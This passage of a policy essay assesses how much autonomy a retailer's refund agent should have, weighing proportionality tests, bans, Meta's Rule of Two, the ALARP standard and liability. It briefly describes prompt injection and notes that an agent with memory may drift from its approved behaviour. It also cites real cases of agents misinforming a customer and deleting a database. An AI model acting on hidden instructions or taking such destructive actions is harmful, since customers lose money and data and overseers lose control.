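The retailer might add that full autonomy catches more fraud. Suppose its agent gives each customer a risk score learned from accounts that staff closed in the past. The score may accurately predict whose accounts staff would have closed, but that doesn't show that these customers cheated, because the past closures reflect staff suspicions as well as actual fraud.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a benefit that depends on an assertion about a person counts towards proportionality only as far as evidence supports that assertion. They derive this rule from the Indian Supreme Court's 2017 judgment on privacy. Under it, the retailer could count a refusal as prevented fraud only to the extent that it can show the refused claim was false, for example by inspecting a sample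 of returned parcels. It could still count faster payments, because these don't depend on any assertion about a person.

They also point out that a trial is evidence only for the combination of people, software and working methods it tested. In one experiment they cite, with 1,298 participants, chatbots working alone did well on medical scenarios, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who relied on their usual resources. Good results for the split design would likewise be weak evidence for full autonomy, because staff made every refusal in that design.

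The rule improves steps 4 and 7 of the procedure, but it can't replace the others. Mukundan and colleagues say that an assessor should compare feasible alternatives, but they don't say how well an alternative has to work. They also focus on the claims AI systems generate about people, so their framework gives less guidance on an agent that pays a refund twice or sends it to the wrong card.

### When would the answer change?

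The 140 lasting errors under full autonomy are the figure most likely to change, because the supplier's next model may make fewer mistakes. We assume that a faster settlement is worth £1 to a customer and that all other figures stay the same.

| Lasting errors under full autonomy | Result |
|---|---|
| 104 or more | Split wins |
| 37 to 103 | Full autonomy wins only if staff savings count |
| 30 to 36 | Full autonomy wins even without staff savings |
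| Fewer than 30 | Full autonomy is both faster and less harmful, so split drops out |

The middle rows follow from the prices above. Staff savings and faster settlements are together worth £4,400, enough to cover 73 errors at £60 each beyond the 30 under split. Faster settlements alone are worth £400, enough to cover six more. The reviewer has to decide how far a saving for the retailer can justify a loss for its customers, and the table shows when that decision matters. It also shows that the test does not automatically favour human staff, since with fewer than 30 errors the retailer would need a good reason to keep people in charge of refusals.

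Split's 95% is uncertain too, because it depends on how many cases reach the staff. If n is the number of cases they receive each month and they can settle 1,500 of them within a day, the share settled within a day is

(10,000 − n + 1,500) / 10,000.

This is 95% when n is 2,000 and exactly 90% when n is 2,500. Above 2,500 cases, the split design falls below the minimum level, and full autonomy is the only design left after step 5.

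Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, examines the same problem in patent offices, courts and scientific peer review, where generative AI makes it easy to submit more documents. Reviewers can do their job properly only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of submissions, L is the time each one needs, and C is the time reviewers have. If V × L grows by a fixed percentage each year, adding staff only delays overload unless capacity keeps growing just as fast. At 30% growth a year, doubling capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. If the retailer's staff cases grew at that rate while total requests and staff capacity stayed the same, split would fall below 90% after about ten months.

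That wouldn't be enough to justify full autonomy. At 2,600 cases, split settles 89% within a day, and staff could bring it back to 90% by settling another 100 cases in time. At six minutes each, those cases would take ten more hours of work a month and cost £200. A reviewer should ask for this cheaper fix before accepting that only full autonomy meets the level.

Overloaded staff might also keep the speed at 95% by examining each case less carefully. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, which are less valid on average. The retailer's speed figures would then look fine while lasting errors rose above 30, so it has to monitor both.

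Some of the differences in the table are too small for one month of data to confirm. Counts of rare errors typically vary by chance by about the square root of the count. The count is 60, give or take 8, for staff only and 50, give or take 7, for drafts, so either could be the less harmful design. The gap between 30 for split and 140 for full autonomy is far too large to be chance. But in a trial of only 500 requests, the retailer should expect one or two lasting errors from split and seven from full autonomy, too few for a confident comparison.

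A month of live testing would expose customers to the 140 errors that the test is supposed to prevent. The retailer could instead run the agent on copies of real requests, much like testing the payroll agent on a copy of the wage ledger. An experienced employee would then check the agent's refusals and the staff's without knowing which were the agent's. This wouldn't show how many customers would have got a wrongful refusal reversed, so the retailer would have to estimate that from past complaints.

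### Limits, an expiry date and triggers for reassessment

The approval for split should describe what the agent may do in terms that software can enforce. Arora and colleagues sort actions into three tiers, which would look like this at the refund desk:

- **Autonomous:** the agent reads the order and pays refunds up to a fixed sum.
- **Advisory:** the agent suggests a decision on a larger refund, and a person decides.
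- **Prohibited:** the agent refuses a refund or closes an account.

The approval might last six months. Lasting errors take three months to confirm, so when the approval expires the reviewer would have complete error figures for its first three months. The EDPB's DPIA template has a field for an end date or expiry conditions, but only for temporary processing. An agent's approval should always expire, because both the agent and its alternatives change. By then, a cheaper and less autonomous design may exist, or a more autonomous one may have become safe.

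Some changes should lead to a new assessment sooner. Cuneo and colleagues list changes in an agent's behaviour, cost, data, model, tools, scale and authority, among others. For the refund desk, the triggers might be:

| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier replaces the model behind the agent | Repeat the tests before the new model handles live requests |
| New tool | The agent gains the ability to close accounts | Block the tool until the reviewer approves it |
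| New data | The agent starts to read customers' messages | Reassess privacy, and test for hidden instructions |
| More work for staff | Staff receive more than 2,500 cases a month | Measure speed and errors again, and consider more staff |
| More harm | Lasting errors exceed 45 in a month | Send more requests to staff while someone investigates |

A limit of 45 errors a month allows for ordinary variation, because chance alone would rarely produce more than that if the true average were still 30.

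After a change of model, Arora and colleagues would check that the agent still gets as many decisions right and also test every boundary between the tiers. A new model might be more accurate overall but start telling customers that they don't qualify for a refund, which amounts to a refusal even if the agent never records one.

An agent can also change without anyone replacing its parts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that an agent that keeps information between sessions may stop behaving as it did when it was approved. It recommends monitoring that runs independently of the agent and doesn't rely on the agent's reports. It also describes an AWS scheme that automatically reduces an agent's autonomy after a security event.

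Reducing an agent's autonomy should follow different rules from increasing it. Under Cuneo and colleagues' method, an organisation may restrict an agent immediately to protect people, but needs a new decision to expand its authority. They add that an absence of incidents is evidence of safety only if the organisation could have detected them. Six months without a reported incident at the refund desk would be poor evidence for more autonomy if nobody had checked the refusals that customers didn't dispute.

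### Who decides, who may object and what the public sees

ForHumanity gives the decision to people inside the organisation. One committee first asks whether an AI system is the only or best solution, and an ethics committee then carries out the proportionality study before deployment. The committees can get detailed information about the system, but their members may depend on managers who want the project to go ahead. Another drawback is that the committee that weighs the harms is not the one that first looked for alternatives.

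Mukundan and colleagues recommend independent assessment if the consequences are severe, the assumptions are disputed, or the organisation's incentives threaten a credible review. The retailer has such an incentive because it keeps the money whenever it wrongly refuses a refund. As with the payroll agent, a reviewer from another department might be enough for the split option, while an application for full autonomy should go to someone outside the company.

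Outsiders can also check part of the evidence. An autonomy certificate of the kind proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* could support the retailer's claim that the agent never refuses a request on its own, but it would not show that the autonomy the retailer asks for is necessary.

Customers should be able to contest individual refusals and the approval itself. A customer who contests a refusal needs a person who can examine the evidence, ignore the agent's suggestion if it lacks support, and pay the refund. The retailer has to give evidence for its suspicion, since an honest customer may have no way to prove that a parcel arrived empty. If the complaint reveals a fault that affected other people, the retailer should reopen their cases.

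Consumer groups and refund staff should also be able to challenge the approval. They might name an alternative the retailer missed, show that a figure is wrong, or report a trigger the retailer ignored. Requiring a reason of this kind would keep the process from becoming a general vote on AI. In its template, the EDPB asks controllers to explain why they did not consult the people affected, but the template gives those people no right to a decision on their objections.

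Chung and Crafer ask the organisation to record which alternatives it rejected and why, what data it used, and how it dealt with objections. They intend this record for auditors and other stakeholders, and don't require the organisation to publish it. Voluntary publication is unlikely to be enough. In a survey of 30 deployed agents cited by Arora and colleagues, 25 had no published internal safety evaluation.

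The retailer should publish its aim, the minimum level and when it set that level, the results for all four designs, the agent's limits, and the reviewer's decision with reasons. It should then report lasting errors every month. It can keep its fraud checks from the public, because dishonest customers could use them to avoid detection, but the reviewer needs to see them. The reviewer should also publish refusals, so other retailers can learn which applications failed and why.

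## Would a ban, a safety threshold or liability do better?

The test rejects full autonomy at the refund desk only if a reviewer judges that 400 faster refunds a month don't justify 110 more lasting errors. Some critics think nobody can make such a judgement rationally. Others object that the answer depends too much on who the reviewer is. Both criticisms are reasons to consider simpler rules, such as a ban, a limit on risk, or a duty to pay for harm.

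### Is there a scale for weighing the two sides?

The legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis objects that balancing assumes conflicting values can be measured in a common unit, as weights can be measured in grams, when no such unit exists. *Rights in the Balance* (Mathews, 2021) discusses at length an example from another critic, Francisco Urbina. A buyer wants a house that is both large and beautiful, but must choose between a large ugly one and a small pretty one. Urbina argues that the buyer has a reason to pick either but no conclusive reason, because size and beauty have no common measure. Comparing the houses by "overall quality" doesn't help, because that quality consists of size and beauty.

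A third critic, Grégoire Webber, accepts that reason can settle some choices between laws. In a passage quoted in Möller's *Proportionality* (2012), he says it is rational to prefer a law that has all the benefits of another and interferes less. He thinks reason can't settle the choice if the milder law lacks some of those benefits. His objection therefore applies only to balancing, not to the strict necessity step. At the refund desk, the split design is faster than the staff-only design and causes fewer lasting errors, so choosing between them doesn't require a common scale, but the comparison with full autonomy does.

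Robert Alexy's reply is that a rough scale is enough. As Ríos Carrillo (2024), in *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*, explains, Alexy grades the harm to a right and the importance of the competing aim as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). In the simplest version, the weight of the right is

W = harm to the right / importance of the aim.

The right prevails if W is above 1, and the aim prevails if it is below 1. If W is exactly 1, the decision-maker may choose either. Alexy compares the right and the aim by their importance under the constitution. Ríos Carrillo defends imprecise comparisons by pointing out that someone looking up can tell that a cloud the size of a house is bigger than one the size of a car without measuring either.

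The formula still depends on reviewers' grades, so it makes their disagreements easy to see but doesn't resolve them. A reviewer who grades a wrongful refusal as moderate and a day's delay as light gets W = 2, and full autonomy fails. A colleague who grades both as light gets W = 1, and the retailer may choose full autonomy.

Aharon Barak compares only the extra gain with the extra burden, so the reviewer has to weigh 400 refunds that arrive sooner against 110 that never arrive, without ranking speed against fairness in general. Barak weighs the two by their importance to society, a standard Urbina would reject for the same reason as "overall quality".

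Möller accepts that there is often no common unit but denies that balancing needs one. For Möller, balancing means making a moral argument that takes account of all the relevant considerations. A common unit isn't enough either. Killing one person to save five with the victim's organs would be wrong, even though lives are being compared with lives.

Möller also points out that if reason can't choose whenever an option has more than one kind of effect, nearly any policy would be as justifiable as any other, since nearly every policy has several. A reviewer at the refund desk would have no more reason to reject full autonomy with 1,400 lasting errors a month than with 140, which is very hard to believe. Mathews adds that people weigh different kinds of considerations against each other all the time. For example, a buyer can sensibly prefer a house that is only slightly less attractive than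 another but has twice as many bedrooms.

The replies show that a reviewer can give good reasons in clear cases. They help less in close cases, and a figure can still hide a value judgement. Webber (2010), in *Proportionality, balancing, and the cult of constitutional rights scholarship*, complains that proportionality "conceals more than it reveals". The single £60 price for every lasting error could hide a value judgement in this way.

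### Does the answer depend on who decides?

People living near Heathrow airport complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the noise of night flights. A chamber of the court ruled in their favour, but in 2003 the court's Grand Chamber ruled for the British government on the same facts. An Australian regulator and a tribunal also disagreed about Bunnings on the same facts.

Urbina compares a judge who balances freely to one appointed by shipwreck survivors. This judge knows no law but tries to be just. The survivors can't predict the judge's decisions, and they may disagree about which considerations are relevant or may suspect improper influence. Urbina would replace balancing with rights that *The Rule of Law Sold Short* summarizes as "narrowly specified and absolute".

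Mathews answers that real judges have a constitutional text, earlier decisions and a specific question to guide them. Constitutions also state rights so broadly that courts would have to invent the narrow categories themselves. Judges would keep much of their discretion and use it to write rules.

This answer is weaker for AI agents, so the case for fixed rules is stronger here than in constitutional law. Like the shipwrecked judge, the first reviewer to decide whether 110 wrongful refusals are too many would have no earlier decisions to follow. Published decisions would help, but only after some years. A regulator writing rules for agents can also make them as specific as it likes, because it isn't bound by the wording of an old charter.

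The next table shows which of the retailer's designs several such rules would allow.

| Rule | Drafts | Split | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent may write and run its own code without limits | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| No agent may refuse a refund or close an account | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Rule of 2, if the agent reads customers' messages | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
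| Rule of 2, if it reads only a form with fixed choices | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Errors as low as reasonably practicable | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Compensation after harm | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### A ban on full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue for the broadest ban. They describe five levels of agent by how much the AI model controls:

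1. The model's output doesn't affect what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a developer wrote.
3. The model chooses which tool to use and with what inputs.
4. The model decides which steps to take and when to stop, using functions that people have provided.
5. The model writes and runs new code.

Only the fifth level counts as fully autonomous, which the paper defines more exactly as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". The paper's best argument for drawing the line there is about security. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can access, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a breach that no developer foresaw.

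They also argue that risk rises with autonomy in general. They reviewed products, surveys and research, and examined how more autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They see both benefits and risks for some values, including efficiency, but no clear benefit from full autonomy. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people caught the error by checking other warning systems.

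Some people who want fully autonomous agents hope that such agents would help explain human intelligence or offset human mistakes. Others expect artificial general intelligence, AI with broad human-level abilities, to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over such a system.

A stronger criticism is that more autonomy doesn't always mean more risk. The case for the ban doesn't include measurements of harm at each level of autonomy, and some measurements point the other way. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and an automatic check stopped far more of Claude Code's dangerous commands than human testers did. But neither system had unlimited freedom to write and run code, so these results count against the claim that risk rises with autonomy more than against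 the ban itself.

The ban wouldn't help the retailer's customers. An agent that decides every refund alone but uses only the tools "pay", "refuse" and "close account" is at level 4, so the ban would allow it and its 140 lasting errors. The ban might cover a coding agent confined to a test environment, though that agent could do much less harm. Whether that agent counts as fully autonomous depends on what "predefined constraints" means.

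A narrower ban on agents that refuse refunds or close accounts would rule out full autonomy at once, without anyone having to run a trial or put a price on errors. But if a later model made only 20 lasting errors a month, the ban would still keep the retailer on the split design, which causes 30. Bans on specific actions should therefore have a review date.

### The Rule of 2

A rule about combinations of powers is more flexible. It began in 2021 as a security rule for browser software. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* applies the idea to agents, which should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

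- They process input that may be untrustworthy.
- They have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- They can change something or communicate with the outside world.

The rule is meant to limit the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. Meta says it is necessary until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse such attacks.

In the AEPD's version, an agent with the first two properties may still act if a person supervises it. For example, an agent that reads incoming emails and can access sensitive files may not send replies by itself. An agent with the last two properties needs guarantees that its information is secure and hasn't been tampered with. An agent with the first and third must have no access to sensitive or personal data.

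At the refund desk, the result depends on how customers apply. If they write messages that the agent reads, both the split design and full autonomy break the rule, because the agent also sees their orders and pays money without supervision. The retailer would have to use the drafts design, which is slower than split and causes 20 more lasting errors. Those error figures come from ordinary requests, so they don't show what would happen if someone found a sentence that made the agent pay any claim.

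The retailer can avoid this choice by giving the agent a form with fixed options and sending written messages only to staff. Split then passes, but so does full autonomy, because paying a refund and refusing one both count as actions under the rule. The rule does not prevent the 140 lasting errors, because no attacker causes them. The AEPD calls the rule a cybersecurity minimum and says it does not cover, among other things, data minimisation or unbiased information.

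The rule's main advantage is that a reviewer can check compliance from the agent's settings in an afternoon. It also handles attacks better than a test based on average error rates, because attackers look for unusual cases. But the supervision it relies on has to work, and the testers who approved most of Claude Code's dangerous commands would still have met the rule's formal requirements.

### As low as reasonably practicable

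The simplest safety threshold is a fixed limit. A limit of 100 lasting errors a month would rule out full autonomy and allow everything else, but it would give a retailer with 60 errors no reason to reduce them to 30.

British health and safety law goes further by requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard engineers usually call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a collapse in an underground roadway, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, which the employer has to prove.

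Let k be the number of times the cost may exceed the benefit before the disproportion is gross. The precaution is required unless

cost > k × harm avoided.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses k = 1. The law doesn't fix k, but at an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, British safety regulators suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

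For the retailer, the precaution is to have staff decide the 2,000 requests that the agent passes on under the split design. The staff time costs about £36 for each lasting error it prevents, less than the £60 a customer would lose, so the retailer must take the precaution even at k = 1. The split design also causes fewer errors than the drafts design and probably needs less staff time, so the standard rules out drafts even though that design gives the agent less autonomy.

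A higher k matters more if the next model makes fewer mistakes. With the delay to 400 refunds included, the precaution costs £4,400 a month:

| k | Staff must keep deciding if full autonomy would cause at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 104 lasting errors a month |
| 2 | 67 |
| 3 | 55 |
| 10 | 38 |

When the number of errors fell between 37 and 103, the reviewer previously had to decide how far the retailer's savings could justify losses to customers. Choosing k settles that question in advance. The choice is still a value judgement, but a regulator can make it once, in public, for every refund desk. This is a good answer to the complaint that results depend on the reviewer, but it doesn't meet Tsakyrakis's objection, because the calculation still requires a price for each harm.

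The standard works best for accidents that people can count and price. It is less useful for deciding whether an agent should read customers' purchase histories at all, because a safety engineer would normally take the activity as given and look for ways to reduce its risks.

### Paying for the harm afterwards

Liability lets the retailer, which knows its business best, choose the design and makes it pay for the results. Nobody has to predict the harm. In a 2024 case, Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline refused the claim and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

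Moffatt had a screenshot of what the chatbot had said, but a customer whose refund an agent refuses may have no evidence beyond the refusal. The retailer holds the logs, the agent may behave differently if someone repeats the request, and the retailer and its supplier can blame each other. The AEPD also warns of the temptation to blame the person supervising an agent for faults in the system's design.

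Few customers will go to court over £60 anyway. Compared with split, full autonomy saves the retailer £4,000 a month in staff time. If every additional lasting error is a wrongful refusal of £60, the retailer also keeps £6,600 that it owes. Let q be the share of the 110 customers who win a claim, and D what each successful claim costs the retailer, including the refund. Liability makes split the cheaper design only if

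110 × q × D > £10,600,

which means that q × D must exceed about £96. If one customer in 20 wins, each successful claim has to cost the retailer more than £1,900. An order to pay the £60 would not be enough even if every customer won. Fines, group claims and lost business could make up the difference, but a retailer can't easily predict them when it chooses a design.

European law only partly solves these problems. The EU's new Product Liability Directive includes software and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. But it applies to injuries, damaged property and lost private data, not to refused refunds, and it is aimed mainly at manufacturers. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would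 have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI.

Liability works better when one identifiable person suffers a large loss and the deployer can afford to pay. If an agent deletes a customer's database, as happened to PocketOS, the victim knows at once, can show what is missing and has good reason to sue.

### Rare disasters and thinly spread harm

Trials and damages are both poor protection against a rare disaster. Suppose an agent that controls a regional power grid has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a blackout that costs £10 billion. The expected harm is £1 million a year, so a reviewer who compared expected harm with savings would approve the agent if it saved £2 million a year. But testers would need about 30,000 years of operation without a blackout to be 95% confident that the chance is no higher than 1 in 10,000. If the chance is actually 1 in 1,000, the expected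 harm is £10 million a year.

Liability gives even less protection. A company worth £50 million can't pay more than that, so its own expected loss from the blackout is only £5,000 a year. A ban is better here. The agent could recommend disconnecting part of the grid but couldn't do so without an operator. This can also do harm if operators react too slowly in an emergency, but a regulator can at least test how quickly they react.

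Harm spread over many deployers is harder to notice. Suppose 500 retailers use the same supplier's agent, and an update causes three more lasting errors a month at each. A reviewer at any one retailer would see the count rise from 30 to 33 and reasonably attribute the increase to chance. Across all the retailers, though, the update wrongs 1,500 more customers a month, and each has lost too little to sue.

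A rise from 15,000 errors to 16,500 would stand out in the retailers' combined figures, because the total normally varies by only about 120 by chance. Retailers should therefore report errors to the supplier or a regulator, and a safety threshold should apply to the supplier's agent across all its customers.

### Using the rules together

Bans and the Rule of 2 work best before the proportionality test. They need no trial data, so they can remove dangerous designs before anyone spends money measuring them. For the designs that remain, the test identifies the least harmful one that meets the retailer's aim. A regulator could then set k for the balancing step, so that a more harmful design must bring benefits worth two or three times the extra harm.

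Liability covers errors that the reviewer failed to foresee, and the application makes claims easier to prove. If the retailer measured 30 lasting errors for the split design and 140 for full autonomy, a wronged customer can show that the retailer knew of a safer option. Approval shouldn't protect a retailer from claims, especially if the retailer gave the reviewer false or incomplete figures. Otherwise retailers would have an incentive to hide the evidence that the gate depends on.

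The proportionality test remains most useful for burdens that are certain and lawful but unnecessary. If the agent reads ten years of a customer's purchases to decide on a £15 refund, there may be no accident or attack to prevent and no loss for the customer to prove. Only the necessity step requires the retailer to explain why reading only last month's order wouldn't have been enough.
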